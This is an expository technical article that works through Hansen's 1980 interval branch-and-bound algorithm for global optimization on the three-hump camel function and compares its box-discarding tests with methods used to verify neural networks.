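# Hansen's box exclusion tests and their counterparts in neural network verification

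## Searching by boxes: finding a minimum and proving a network safe

Global optimization looks for the lowest value a function takes anywhere in a region, not just near a starting point. Neural network verification, a much younger field, tries to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a region. The condition might be that a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn toward the other aircraft, or that an image classifier gives the same label after any small change to the pixels. Both problems involve infinitely many points, and programs in both fields often handle them by dividing the region into boxes and discarding boxes until the answer is clear.

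Hansen's *Global Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (1980) describes an algorithm of this kind for functions with continuous second derivatives. It has four tests for discarding a box or part of one: a comparison with the best value found so far, a test on the signs of first derivatives, another on the signs of second derivatives, and an interval version of Newton's method. Some network verifiers also discard boxes, and a few use bounds on derivatives to do so. Their tests can closely resemble Hansen's, but discarding a box does not always establish the same thing in the two fields.

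### Interval arithmetic

A box is a product of closed intervals, one for each input variable. With two variables, it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The initial box is the whole region over which the minimum is sought or the property must hold.

A program can cover every point of a box at once by computing with intervals instead of numbers. Addition and subtraction follow the rules $[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\,b+d]$ and $[a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\,b-c]$, and a product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. Applying these rules step by step to a formula gives an enclosure, an interval guaranteed to contain every value the function takes on the box. Kearfott explains in *Interval Computations* that the program rounds each lower endpoint down and each upper endpoint up, so rounding can widen the interval but never push a true value out of it.

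An enclosure bounds a function on a continuum, including the points between any samples. Hansen used this to answer what he called a common misconception among optimization researchers, that no computation could bound a global minimum infallibly. They reasoned that a program samples a function at only finitely many points, and the function could dip between them.

Interval arithmetic can give bounds wider than a network's true output range. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that computes $2x$ in one neuron and $-x$ in another, then adds them. The result is $x$, so the true range on $[0,1]$ is $[0,1]$. Interval arithmetic gives $[0,2]-[0,1]=[-1,2]$, which is three times as wide. To reach the upper end, 2, the input would have to be 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second. Interval arithmetic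 allows this because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as if they could vary separately, which is known as the dependency problem.

Splitting the interval tightens the bounds. The same computation gives $[-\tfrac12,1]$ on $[0,\tfrac12]$ and $[0,\tfrac32]$ on $[\tfrac12,1]$, so the function lies within $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac32]$. With $n$ equal pieces the combined result is $[-\tfrac1n,\,1+\tfrac1n]$, and the excess goes to zero as the pieces shrink.

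Rewriting the formula can also help. Wang and colleagues carry the expressions $2x$ and $-x$ through the network instead of their numerical ranges, so the sum is exactly $x$. Linear bound propagation, the technique behind most current verifiers, develops this idea by computing, layer by layer, linear functions of the input that lie below and above the output on the whole box. CROWN is the best-known method. The minimum of a linear lower bound $p^\top x+q$ on a box with center $\hat x$ and half-widths $r_i$ is $p^\top\hat x-\sum_i|p_i|r_i+q$.

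### The branch-and-bound loop

A program can use enclosures to search a region by splitting it into boxes. Kearfott (1998), in *Interval Analysis*, describes the usual loop for minimization. The program keeps a list of boxes, which starts with only the initial box. It takes a box from the list and computes a lower bound for the function on that box. It also evaluates the function at single points, often box midpoints, and stores the lowest value found so far, called the incumbent. The incumbent is an upper bound on the global minimum because the function actually takes that value. If the lower bound on a box exceeds the incumbent, the box cannot contain the global minimum, so the program discards it. Otherwise, the program bisects the box, usually across its widest side, and adds the halves to the list.

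This bare version works, but Du and Kearfott found in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization* that it generally ends with a cluster of undecided boxes around each minimizer unless the lower bounds are exact. Near a smooth minimum the function rises only with the square of the distance, so its values on a neighboring box may exceed the incumbent by less than the excess width of the enclosure, and the box cannot be discarded. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Tests on derivatives were introduced as a remedy, but they require the derivatives to exist.

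### ReLU networks, smooth networks and their derivatives

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector, and every layer but the last then applies an activation function to each coordinate. The most common activation function is the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which has slope 0 for negative $z$, slope 1 for positive $z$ and a kink at zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. The initial box divides into polyhedra, and on each one the network is a linear function plus a constant.

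A ReLU network has a gradient almost everywhere. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, outside a set of measure zero, the matrix of first derivatives is the product of the weight matrices with diagonal matrices between them that record which ReLUs are active. At a kink, the usual substitute is Clarke's generalized gradient, the convex hull of the limits of nearby gradients. For a single ReLU at zero, it is the interval $[0,1]$. A stationary point is then a point whose generalized gradient contains zero.

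The chain rule needs care at the ReLU's kink. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. At $x=0$, however, the chain rule with generalized gradients gives $[0,1]+[0,1]=[0,2]$. This set contains the right answer but also zero, so the point looks as if it might be stationary. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) stresses that the generalized chain rule gives a set containing the generalized gradient, not in general one equal to it. Such a set is safe for excluding stationary points, though it may fail to exclude points that are not stationary. The ordinary chain rule is not safe, since with the common convention that the ReLU's slope at zero is 0, it gives a derivative of 0 here instead of 1. According to *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), almost every choice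 of weights avoids such failures, but a proof about a particular network cannot rely on this because its weights may be an exception.

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero inside every linear piece and do not exist at the kinks. The hyperbolic tangent and softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, are smooth, and both have first derivatives between 0 and 1. The second derivative of the hyperbolic tangent lies between about $-0.77$ and $0.77$, and that of softplus is positive and at most $\tfrac14$. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives these ranges. A network built from these activations has a continuous gradient and a continuous matrix of second derivatives, as Hansen's algorithm assumes. The sharpened softplus $\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$ approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows, but its second derivative at zero is $\beta/4$, which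 grows without limit. A ReLU network smoothed very tightly therefore has second derivatives everywhere, but they are of little practical use.

### Verification as minimization

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* how to turn a verification question into a minimization. If the property is a linear inequality on the network's output, $a^\top f(x)>b$, then the margin function $m(x)=a^\top f(x)-b$ is positive exactly where the network satisfies the property. When several inequalities are joined by "and", the margin is the minimum of their margins, and when they are joined by "or", it is the maximum. In the robustness problem that Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) treat as standard in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, the margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score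 of any other label. (Taking a minimum or maximum puts kinks in the margin function even when the network is smooth, but a verifier that needs smoothness can check the other labels one at a time.) The property holds on the initial box if and only if the minimum of $m$ there is positive.

Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, each in $[-2,2]$, and output $y=-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$. The task is to prove $y>-5$, which means showing that the margin $m=y+5$ is positive. On the whole box, $x_1+x_2$ lies in $[-4,4]$, so interval arithmetic allows each ReLU to be as large as 4 and gives only $m\ge-3$. Halving the range of $x_1$ gives $m\ge-1$ on each half, which is still not enough. Halving the range of $x_2$ as well leaves four squares. On the square where both inputs are negative or zero, the ReLU of $x_1+x_2$ is 0 and the other is at most 4, so $m\ge1$.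 On a square where the inputs have opposite signs, each ReLU is at most 2, so again $m\ge1$. The other two squares follow by symmetry. All four squares can therefore be discarded, which empties the list and completes the proof after seven boxes.

A minimization program would have gone on to locate the minimum, which is 1, at the corners $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$. The verifier can stop sooner because its threshold is zero from the start. An optimizer's threshold is the incumbent, the lowest value found so far, which starts high and falls as the search finds better points. Bunel and colleagues turn the optimizer into a verifier by setting the incumbent to 0 before the loop begins. This makes boxes easier to discard, because an optimizer with an incumbent of 0.5 has to keep a box with lower bound 0.2, but a verifier can discard it.

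Verification only needs a yes or no answer, so clusters of boxes around the minimizer are also less of a problem. When the minimum margin is 1, the search can discard even the boxes next to the minimizer once the excess width falls below 1. When the margin is 0.0001, the excess width must fall below 0.0001, and clusters become a problem again.

Refuting the property can take much less time than proving it, because one input with $m(x)\le0$ ends the search, however many boxes remain. Many verifiers look for such an input by ordinary gradient descent before they compute any bounds. Rounding matters here too. Hansen evaluated the function at a point in interval arithmetic and took the upper end of the result as the incumbent, so that the incumbent was always a true upper bound. The field's annual competition handles rounding less rigorously. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks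 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers run each proposed counterexample through a fixed reference program. If the program's output misses the violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against a rival tool that proved the property.

A verifier can also run out of time. The competition gives 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, 0 for "unknown" or a timeout, and $-150$ for a wrong answer.

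A verifier can split a ReLU network's neurons as well as its input box. Splitting a neuron creates one case where its ReLU is active and one where it is not. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting the input works very well with few inputs and often fails on large networks. The competition's aircraft networks have five inputs, but its CIFAR-100 image classifiers have 3,072, which is far too many to bisect even once each. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses both kinds of split. PyRAT, in third place, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Hansen's tests apply to boxes in the input space, so their natural counterparts are in the verification of networks with few inputs.

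### Two reasons for discarding a box

In the toy example, the search discarded every box because a lower bound showed that the margin was positive throughout it. We can call this discarding by value. Each such bound proves the network safe on its box, regardless of the rest of the search.

A program can also discard a box by location, that is, because no global minimizer lies in it. Changing the toy property to $y>-3$ makes the margin $m=3-|x_1+x_2|$. In the box where both inputs lie in $[1,1.9]$, the gradient is $(-1,-1)$ everywhere, so increasing either input lowers the margin. There is always room to increase an input, because the box does not touch the edge of the initial box. No point in the box can therefore be a global minimizer, and an optimizer may discard the box. But the box is not safe, because the margin at $(1.9,1.9)$ is $-0.8$.

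The answer is still correct. The property is false, and the worst violation, $m=-1$ at the corner $(2,2)$, is in another box, which no valid lower bound can remove. In general, the margin function is continuous and the initial box is closed and bounded, so the minimum occurs at some point $x^*$. Discarding by location never removes $x^*$. If the list becomes empty, $x^*$ must have been in a box discarded by value, so $m(x^*)>0$. No point has a lower margin than $x^*$, so the property holds everywhere, including in the boxes discarded by location. When several minimizers tie, it is enough that discarding by location leaves at least one of them.

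This most easily goes wrong at the edge of the initial box. The point $(2,2)$ is a global minimizer even though the gradient there is $(-1,-1)$, because the region ends there. Hansen therefore kept edge points whenever a test showed only that there was no stationary minimum. Network properties usually set hard limits on the inputs, so a minimum on the edge is not unusual.

Once the threshold is zero, Hansen's comparison with the incumbent discards boxes by value, while his other three tests discard them by location. Those three can remove a box whose lower bound is still far below zero, but they don't show whether that box is safe until the whole search has finished. If time runs out first, the inputs in boxes discarded by value are still known to be safe, but the safety of those in boxes discarded by location is unknown.

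That makes no difference to a competition score, but it matters to a user who wants to know which parts of the input region are secure. ReluVal, the verifier of Wang and colleagues, has an optional mode that divides the input region into secure subintervals and subintervals that each contain at least one violation. In that mode, ReluVal could not simply drop the box $[1,1.9]\times[1,1.9]$ from the list, because only part of it is secure.

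## Hansen's 1980 algorithm worked through on one function

Several parts of Hansen's algorithm are older than his paper. Madsen and Skelboe, in *The Early Days of Interval Global Optimization*, find the essentials in one section of Ramon Moore's 1966 book on interval analysis. Moore reduced a box if the function was monotone on it, tried an interval Newton method on the stationary points, and split the box when neither helped. Splitting every side of an $n$-dimensional box into $N$ pieces takes $N^n$ evaluations, which is impractical for more than a few variables. Skelboe's *Computation of rational interval functions* (1974) refined only the pieces that determined the ends of the computed range. Moore combined this strategy with his own tests in 1976.

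Moore wanted to find the range of a rational function. Hansen noticed that the lower end of that range is the global minimum, but he also wanted to know where the minimum occurs. He solved the problem for one variable in 1979 and for several in 1980. In his 2004 textbook with G. William Walster, Hansen dates the monotonicity test, the incumbent and the concavity test to the 1980 paper, although the monotonicity test is better credited to Moore's book.

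Kearfott points out in *A Review of Techniques in the Verified Solution of Constrained Global Optimization* that some authors use the name "Hansen's algorithm" for a simplified version whose only test is the comparison with the incumbent. Hansen's own programs used all four tests.

### The three-hump camel function

Hansen illustrates the algorithm on a standard test function of two variables,

$$f(x)=2x_1^2-1.05x_1^4+\tfrac16x_1^6-x_1x_2+x_2^2 .$$

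Its global minimum is 0, at the origin. It also has local minima near $\pm(1.75,\,0.87)$, where its value is about 0.30, and saddle points near $\pm(1.07,\,0.535)$. The gradient is zero at all five points, so a method that only looked for stationary points would find four that nobody wants. The first derivatives are

$$g_1=4x_1-4.2x_1^3+x_1^5-x_2,\qquad g_2=2x_2-x_1,$$

and the second derivatives are $h_{11}=4-12.6x_1^2+5x_1^4$, $h_{22}=2$ and $-1$ for the mixed one.

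For a fixed $x_1$ the function is lowest at $x_2=x_1/2$. Hence $f(x)\ge1.75x_1^2-1.05x_1^4+\tfrac16x_1^6$ everywhere, which gives an independent check on what the tests remove.

Below, $X=X_1\times\dots\times X_n$ is the current box, $\hat x$ is its center and $\bar f$ is the incumbent.

### Monotonicity

The program starts with the derivative test that needs the least computation. It computes an enclosure $[\underline g_i,\overline g_i]$ of each partial derivative on the box. If $\underline g_i\ge0$, the function never falls as $x_i$ grows, so it is lowest where $x_i$ is smallest. The program shrinks $X_i$ to its lower endpoint, and the box loses a dimension. If $\underline g_i>0$, the box contains no stationary point, so the program deletes the whole box, except for any points of the initial box's edge that lie on the face where $x_i$ is smallest. When $\overline g_i\le0$ or $\overline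 g_i<0$, the same rules apply with the upper endpoint.

Sometimes every side of the box shrinks to zero, leaving a single point. The program evaluates $f$ there, and a value below the incumbent replaces it.

On the box $[2,3]\times[0,1]$, the derivative $g_2$ lies in $2[0,1]-[2,3]=[-3,0]$. It is never positive, so the program keeps only the face $x_2=1$. The enclosure of $g_1$, $[-74.4,\,221.4]$, includes both negative and positive values, so it does not determine the sign of $g_1$.

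That width comes mostly from the dependency problem, so it depends on how the derivative is written. In their 2004 book, Hansen and Walster write the same derivative as $g_1=x_1\big((x_1^2-2.1)^2-0.41\big)-x_2$. Interval arithmetic on this form gives $[5.4,\,141.6]$ on the box, which is positive throughout. If the box is in the interior of the initial box, the program can now delete all of it instead of reducing it to a face.

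Hansen also takes the box $[0,1]\times[2,3]$, where $g_2$ lies in $[3,6]$. If the initial box has the same range for $x_1$ but extends below $x_2=2$, Hansen deletes all of this box except the points $(0,2)$ and $(1,2)$, which are on the edge of the initial box. He adds that with more variables, keeping the entire face $x_2=2$ might be simpler.

This is more cautious than necessary. Since $f$ rises with $x_2$, a point in the initial box slightly below $(0,2)$ has a lower value. Ratz (1992), in *An Inclusion Algorithm for Global Optimization in a Portable PASCAL-XSC Implementation*, uses a sharper rule in his version of Hansen's method. When $\underline g_i>0$, his program keeps the face if the lower endpoint of $X_i$ is also the lower endpoint of the initial box in that coordinate. Otherwise, it deletes the box. Here it would delete both points.

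### Concavity

At a minimum in the interior of the initial box, the matrix of second derivatives must be positive semidefinite, so every diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ must be at least zero. The program computes an enclosure $[u_i,v_i]$ of each $h_{ii}$ on the box being tested. If $v_i<0$ for even one $i$, the function curves downward along the $x_i$ direction throughout that box, so the box cannot contain a minimum in the interior of the initial box.

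Hansen finds that $h_{11}$ lies in $[-5.196,\,-2.55]$ on any box with $x_1$ in $[1,1.1]$, whatever the range of $x_2$. The program therefore deletes such a box unless it touches the edge of the initial box. If $x_2$ ranges over $[0,1]$, the deleted box contains a saddle point. The gradient is zero there, so neither the monotonicity test nor the Newton step could have removed that point.

Hansen's interval comes from the nested form $h_{11}=4+x_1^2(5x_1^2-12.6)$. The expanded polynomial gives $[-6.246,\,-1.280]$, and the true range is about $[-3.93,\,-3.6]$, so either form is enough for the test here. On $[2,3]\times[0,1]$ he uses the expanded form and gets $[-29.4,\,358.6]$, although the nested form would have given the exact range, $[33.6,\,295.6]$. With either form, the test correctly fails to exclude that box, because the function is convex there.

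For this function, $h_{11}$ is negative only where $|x_1|$ is between about 0.61 and 1.47, so the concavity test can remove boxes only within those two strips. It doesn't help near the minima, where many of the small boxes accumulate, because a smooth function curves upward around a typical minimum. To save a little work, Hansen suggested that once the lower ends $u_i$ are all nonnegative on a box, the program skip the test on every part of that box, since it must fail there too.

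A point on the edge of the initial box can be a minimum even where the function bends downward. Hansen's program therefore replaces the current box with the smallest box containing all its points on that edge. If that is the whole current box, the program skips the test. Ratz's program again keeps less. When $h_{ii}<0$, a minimizer can only be where $x_i$ is at one end of its initial range, so his program keeps only the edge points on those faces.

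### The quadratic method

The plain cutoff test, which compares a box's lower bound with the incumbent, removes the whole box or none of it. In 1980 Hansen mentioned this comparison only for the boxes left at the end. During the search he used a quadratic method, which removes the parts of a box where the function must exceed the incumbent, even when it cannot remove the whole box.

The method starts from Taylor's theorem. With $t=y-\hat x$ and two variables, a point $y$ of the box can have $f(y)\le\bar f$ only if

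$$t_1g_1+t_2g_2+\tfrac12\left(t_1^2h_{11}+t_1t_2h_{21}+t_2^2h_{22}\right)\le \bar f-f(\hat x).$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the derivatives at the center, and $h_{21}$ is twice the mixed second derivative, because Hansen writes the matrix in triangular form and counts each mixed term once. The second derivatives belong to unknown points between $\hat x$ and $y$, so the program replaces them by enclosures $H_{11}$, $H_{21}$ and $H_{22}$. (Hansen expands the function one variable at a time, which lets some arguments of these enclosures be single numbers and makes them narrower.)

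To restrict $x_1$, the program replaces $t_2$ by its whole range, $T_2=X_2-\hat x_2$. The condition becomes an inequality in one unknown,

$$A+Bt_1+Ct_1^2\le0,$$

$$A=f(\hat x)-\bar f+T_2g_2+\tfrac12T_2^2H_{22},\quad B=g_1+\tfrac12T_2H_{21},\quad C=\tfrac12H_{11}.$$

Let $a_1$ and $c_1$ be the lower ends of $A$ and $C$, and let $B=[b_1,b_2]$. The smallest value the left side can take at a given $t$ is

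$$q(t)=\begin{cases}a_1+b_1t+c_1t^2 & \text{if } t\ge0,\\ a_1+b_2t+c_1t^2 & \text{if } t<0.\end{cases}$$

Wherever $q(t)>0$, the function certainly exceeds the incumbent, so the program deletes those values of $x_1$. Finding them only requires the roots of quadratics, rounded so that the program never deletes values outside this set. When $c_1$ is negative, $q$ is positive only between its roots, so the deletion can split the interval in two. When $c_1$ is positive, the method usually trims the ends of the interval instead.

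Hansen's paper lists the solution for each combination of signs. The list has errors when $a_1=0$, as he and Walster acknowledged in 2004, though the analysis behind it was correct.

The worked example uses the box $X=[0,1]\times[0,1]$. The monotonicity test fails, with $g_1$ in $[-5.2,\,5]$ and $g_2$ in $[-1,\,2]$, and so does the concavity test, with $h_{11}$ in $[-8.6,\,9]$. At the center, $f=0.43698$ and the gradient is $(1.00625,\,0.5)$. Hansen gives the incumbent as 0.2, but the intervals he prints for $A$ match an incumbent of 0.1, so the calculation below uses $\bar f=0.1$.

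For $x_2$, the inequality is $[-1.2412,\,1.9652]+[0,1]\,t_2+t_2^2\le0$. It allows any $t_2$ in $[-1.7212,\,1.1141]$. Adding the center value 0.5 gives an interval that contains all of $[0,1]$, so the program removes nothing.

For $x_1$, the inequality is

$$[0.0870,\,0.8370]+[0.5062,\,1.5063]\,t_1+[-4.3,\,4.5]\,t_1^2\le0.$$

The roots of $q$ are $-0.0505$ and $0.2128$, so the program can delete the values of $x_1$ between 0.4495 and 0.7128 for every $x_2$ in the box. Hansen prints roots twice as large, as if he had divided by $c_1$ instead of $2c_1$, and so deletes everything from 0.39907 to 0.92555. The error removes no minimizer here, because $f$ is above 0.2 on the extra strips, but the results of a program with this error would no longer be guaranteed.

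With the incumbent at $\bar f=0.2$, as Hansen states it, the same calculation removes only the values from 0.538 to 0.580, about a sixth as much.

Because this method compares function values, it can delete edge points as safely as interior ones. Hansen also allowed a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for users who only want to know the minimum value. The program then deletes points where $f(y)>\bar f-\varepsilon$. Eventually it deletes the entire initial box, and once the list is empty, the minimum must lie between $\bar f-\varepsilon$ and $\bar f$. However, the program may have deleted the minimizer.

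### The interval Newton step

The Newton step ignores the incumbent and looks for points where the gradient is zero. Any such point $y$ in the box satisfies

$$g(\hat x)+J\,(y-\hat x)=0$$

for some matrix $J$ in $J(X)$, an interval matrix that encloses the second derivatives. The program finds a set that contains every solution and discards the rest of the box.

It first preconditions the system by taking the midpoint of each entry of $J(X)$, computing an approximate inverse $R$ of the resulting matrix, and multiplying the system by $R$. With $b=R\,g(\hat x)$ and $M=R\,J(X)$, the system becomes $b+M(y-\hat x)=0$. On a small box, $M$ is close to the identity matrix, so each equation depends mainly on one variable.

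The program then makes one Gauss-Seidel sweep, solving each equation for its own variable:

$$Y_i=X_i\cap\left(\hat x_i-\frac{b_i+\sum_{j\ne i}M_{ij}(X_j-\hat x_j)}{M_{ii}}\right).$$

As soon as it has a narrower interval for one variable, it uses that interval in the remaining equations. If some $Y_i$ is empty, the box has no stationary point. If $M_{ii}$ contains zero, the division can produce two half-infinite intervals, and the part of $X_i$ between them is a gap that the program can remove. (In some cases the result also proves that a stationary point exists and is unique.)

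On the box $[0,1]\times[0,1]$, the matrices are

$$J(X)=\begin{pmatrix}[-8.6,\,9]&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad R\approx\begin{pmatrix}-3.333&-1.667\\-1.667&-0.333\end{pmatrix},$$

$$M\approx\begin{pmatrix}[-28.33,\,30.33]&0\\ [-14.67,\,14.67]&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b\approx\begin{pmatrix}-4.1875\\-1.8438\end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower equation gives $x_2$ a range of about $-4.99$ to $9.68$, which does not restrict it. The upper equation is $[-28.33,\,30.33]\,(y_1-0.5)=4.1875$. Its solutions have $y_1\le0.3522$ or $y_1\ge0.6380$, so no stationary point has $x_1$ between those values.

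In this example, preconditioning makes the gap about two and a half times as wide. Without it, the equation for $x_1$ contains $x_2$, and letting $x_2$ range over $[0,1]$ shrinks the gap to between 0.444 and 0.559. Multiplying by $R$ combines the two equations in the proportion $2g_1+g_2$, which cancels $x_2$.

The program makes only one sweep before it returns to the other tests. Repeating the step would locate a stationary point very accurately, but that work is wasted if the point is a saddle or a poor local minimum.

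### Points on the edge of the initial box

Hansen's program skips the Newton step's reduction of a variable whenever that reduction would remove edge points from the box, since this could discard a minimum on the edge. For boxes that touch the edge, the program therefore relies mainly on the monotonicity test and the quadratic method.

Hansen considered a cleaner alternative, which was to treat the interior, the faces, the edges of the faces and so on as separate boxes. A minimum in the interior of a face is stationary with respect to the variables that can still vary there, so the Newton step works. But an $n$-dimensional box has $3^n$ such pieces, including $2n$ faces and $2^n$ corners, which makes 243 pieces for five variables. Hansen advised against separating them all at the start, and suggested doing it only under special circumstances. The monotonicity test already produces some of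 the lower-dimensional boxes when it reduces a box to a face. Ratz's program adds the relevant parts of the edge to the list after a Newton step that might have deleted them.

### Order of the tests and splitting

The program runs the monotonicity and concavity tests first and then interleaves the quadratic method and the Newton step. It begins with the variables for which the quadratic method gives a single interval, followed by those for which the Newton step does. Each narrower interval helps with the variables that come after it. The variables likely to produce gaps come last, because until the program splits the box, it has to keep using the whole interval, gap included.

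In the example, the quadratic method leaves $x_1$ in $[0,\,0.4495]$ or $[0.7128,\,1]$, and the Newton step leaves $[0,\,0.3522]$ or $[0.6380,\,1]$. A minimizer must satisfy both, so the program keeps

$$[0,\,0.3522]\times[0,1]\quad\text{and}\quad[0.7128,\,1]\times[0,1].$$

Hansen's printed result for $x_1$ is $[0,\,0.35223]$ and $[0.92555,\,1]$. The doubled roots account for the difference. If the incumbent really were 0.2, the quadratic method's gap would fall entirely inside the Newton step's gap, and the intervals would be $[0,\,0.3522]$ and $[0.6380,\,1]$.

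The concavity test should soon delete the box on the right, since $h_{11}$ is negative throughout it. But the nested formula gives $h_{11}$ an upper bound of 0.14, which is slightly too high for the test to succeed. Writing $h_{11}$ as $5(x_1^2-1.26)^2-3.938$ gives the interval $[-3.6,\,-1.11]$, and the test deletes the box at once.

Using every gap could produce too many boxes, because a gap in each of $n$ variables would cut the box into $2^n$ parts. Hansen used only the largest gap, or at most the largest three. *Box-Splitting Strategies for the Interval Gauss-Seidel Step in a Global Optimization Method* (Ratz, 1994) describes a way to use all of them. Whenever a gap appears, Ratz's program stores the part of the box on one side and continues with the other. With $n$ gaps, this produces at most $n+1$ boxes.

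If there is no gap and the box is still more than 75% of its former width, Hansen's program bisects it. The program next takes the box from the list that has been there longest. By 2004 Hansen and Walster preferred the box with the smallest lower bound, because it is more likely to contain the minimizer and so to produce a good incumbent early.

### Hansen's runs

Hansen ran the algorithm on the camel function from the initial box $[-2,4]\times[-2,4]$, which contains all five stationary points, with tolerances of $10^{-4}$. After eight steps the list held six boxes. After fifteen it held one, which was still too wide, and the algorithm finished on the sixteenth step. The final bounds put the minimum value between $-1.24\times10^{-11}$ and $1.12\times10^{-10}$. They are far tighter than the tolerances required because the Newton step converges very quickly once a box is small.

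He then used an initial box two million units wide. Its area is about $10^{11}$ times larger, but the run took only 46 steps.

Both runs assumed that the minimum was in the interior, so the program could ignore all the edge rules. The function is also a favorable case for huge boxes, since its highest powers dominate far from the origin and the derivatives keep their signs over large distances. Later experience was mostly similar, though. The 2004 book reports tests in which making the initial box about 900,000 times wider multiplied the running time by 4.4 on average, and by 265 in one case.

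Hansen gave detailed results for this function only and described it as typical of the two- and three-variable problems he had tried. He had not proved that the algorithm always converges, and he expected it to be very slow on highly oscillatory functions. Neither limitation affects the correctness of the bounds when the algorithm finishes.

### Functions with fewer derivatives

The concavity test, the quadratic method and the Newton step, as Hansen presents them, all use second derivatives. At the end of the paper he considers functions that have only continuous first derivatives. The monotonicity test still works, and a linear method can replace the quadratic one. If $G$ is an enclosure of the gradient on the box, a point $y$ can have a value no higher than the incumbent only if the inequality

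$$f(\hat x)+(y-\hat x)^{\top}G\le\bar f$$

holds for some gradient vector in $G$. To restrict one variable $x_j$, the program lets the others range over their intervals, which leaves $U+Vt_j\le0$ with

$$U=f(\hat x)-\bar f+\sum_{i\ne j}(X_i-\hat x_i)\,G_i,\qquad V=G_j .$$

It deletes the values of $t_j$ for which the lower end of $U+Vt_j$ is positive.

On $[0,1]\times[0,1]$ with $\bar f=0.1$, the linear method removes nothing from the camel function's box, because the gradient varies too much. On the smaller box $[0.3,\,0.7]\times[0.3,\,0.7]$, it removes about 63% of the area. The monotonicity test fails there for both variables, because $g_1$ lies in $[-0.046,\,2.242]$, using the tighter formula, and $g_2$ in $[-0.1,\,1.1]$. For $x_1$, however, $U=[0.117,\,0.557]$, and $U+Vt_1$ is certainly positive when $t_1$ exceeds $-0.052$. The program therefore deletes every point with $x_1$ above 0.448.

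These deletions are based on the value of $f$, so if a margin function replaced $f$ and the threshold were zero, the same inequality would prove that part of a box is safe. Hansen found the linear method less efficient than the quadratic one on problems with few variables, and did not know how the two would compare on problems with many.

Hansen said in 1980 only that a different and very slow approach was possible for functions that are continuous but not differentiable. By 2004 he and Walster had a better one, hull consistency, which solves a formula for one occurrence of a variable while everything else ranges over its interval. Their most striking example is $f(x)=x^2(2+\sin\pi x)$ on the interval $[2,10^{30}]$. Since $f(1)=2$, the incumbent is 2, and a minimizer must satisfy $x^2(2+\sin\pi x)\le2$. The factor in parentheses is always between 1 and 3, so $x^2$ is at most 2 and $x$ is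 at most $\sqrt2$. This single calculation deletes the whole interval, which contains about $10^{30}$ local maxima and minima, without using derivatives.

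## What each test contributed in later interval solvers

Hansen timed his algorithm only as a whole, so his runs do not show how much work each test saved. Later authors added parts to similar solvers or removed them, then ran each version on the same functions. Most of these experiments measure what a test adds to a solver that already has several other tests, which can be much less than it would contribute alone.

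### A solver improved in steps

The most detailed comparison is by Markót and Schichl, in *Bound constrained interval global optimization in the COCONUT Environment*. They started with a solver that used the cutoff test, the monotonicity test and the interval Newton step, but no concavity test. They rebuilt it in COCONUT, a software environment for global optimization developed at the University of Vienna, and changed one part or a small group of parts at a time. They tested it on 164 functions: 110 with up to 5 variables, 44 with 6 to 20, and 10 with 21 to 50. The time limit for each function was one, five or ten minutes, depending on its group.

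For each change they kept, the table shows how many functions the solver could handle both before and after the change, how many of those it then handled at least 2% faster or slower, and how many it could handle only after the change.

| Change | Solved before and after | Faster | Slower | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper method of computing gradients | 100 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear pruning, second-order bounds and tighter gradients, together | 101 | 5 | 13 | 0 |
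| Slopes of the gradient instead of second derivatives | 101 | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Local search for a better incumbent | 102 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Newton steps around approximate minimizers | 102 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Constraint propagation | 112 | 59 | 7 | 9 |

Constraint propagation had the largest effect. It works backward through a formula, from a bound on the result to bounds on the variables, and Hansen and Walster's hull consistency is one form of it. It takes only a few function evaluations, so the solver ran it on every box. The average speedup was 21-fold, although the solver was no faster on 53 of the 112 functions. Markót and Schichl used it to discard both points where $f$ is higher than the incumbent and points that fail the first-order conditions for a minimum, but they report only the combined effect of the two uses.

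The linear pruning in the second row is essentially Hansen's linear method. Markót and Schichl tested it together with two other quick additions because none of the three made much difference on its own. With all three, the solver took about 8% longer on average on the 13 functions that slowed down and about 25% less time on the 5 that sped up. This is weak evidence against the method, since linear pruning depends on a good incumbent and the solver did not yet have the local search. The solver also already had the monotonicity test, so the pruning was applied only to boxes where that test had failed.

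The finished solver performed roughly as well as BARON, a leading commercial program that combines convex relaxations with interval methods. BARON could not handle trigonometric functions, so the comparison covered only 130 of the 164 problems. BARON solved 107 of them and the interval solver solved 88, but on the 81 that both solved, the interval solver took about 26% less time on average. BARON solved more problems mainly because it did better on a group of least-squares problems with 6 to 20 variables.

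### The monotonicity test and its replacement by slopes

Csendes and Pintér (1993), in *The impact of accelerating tools on the interval subdivision algorithm*, ran a simple branch-and-bound program with and without the monotonicity test, whereas Markót and Schichl never switched off that test alone. With the test, an interval method completely solved all the standard test problems for the first time. Csendes and Pintér credit both the test and a new implementation that could store a much longer list of boxes.

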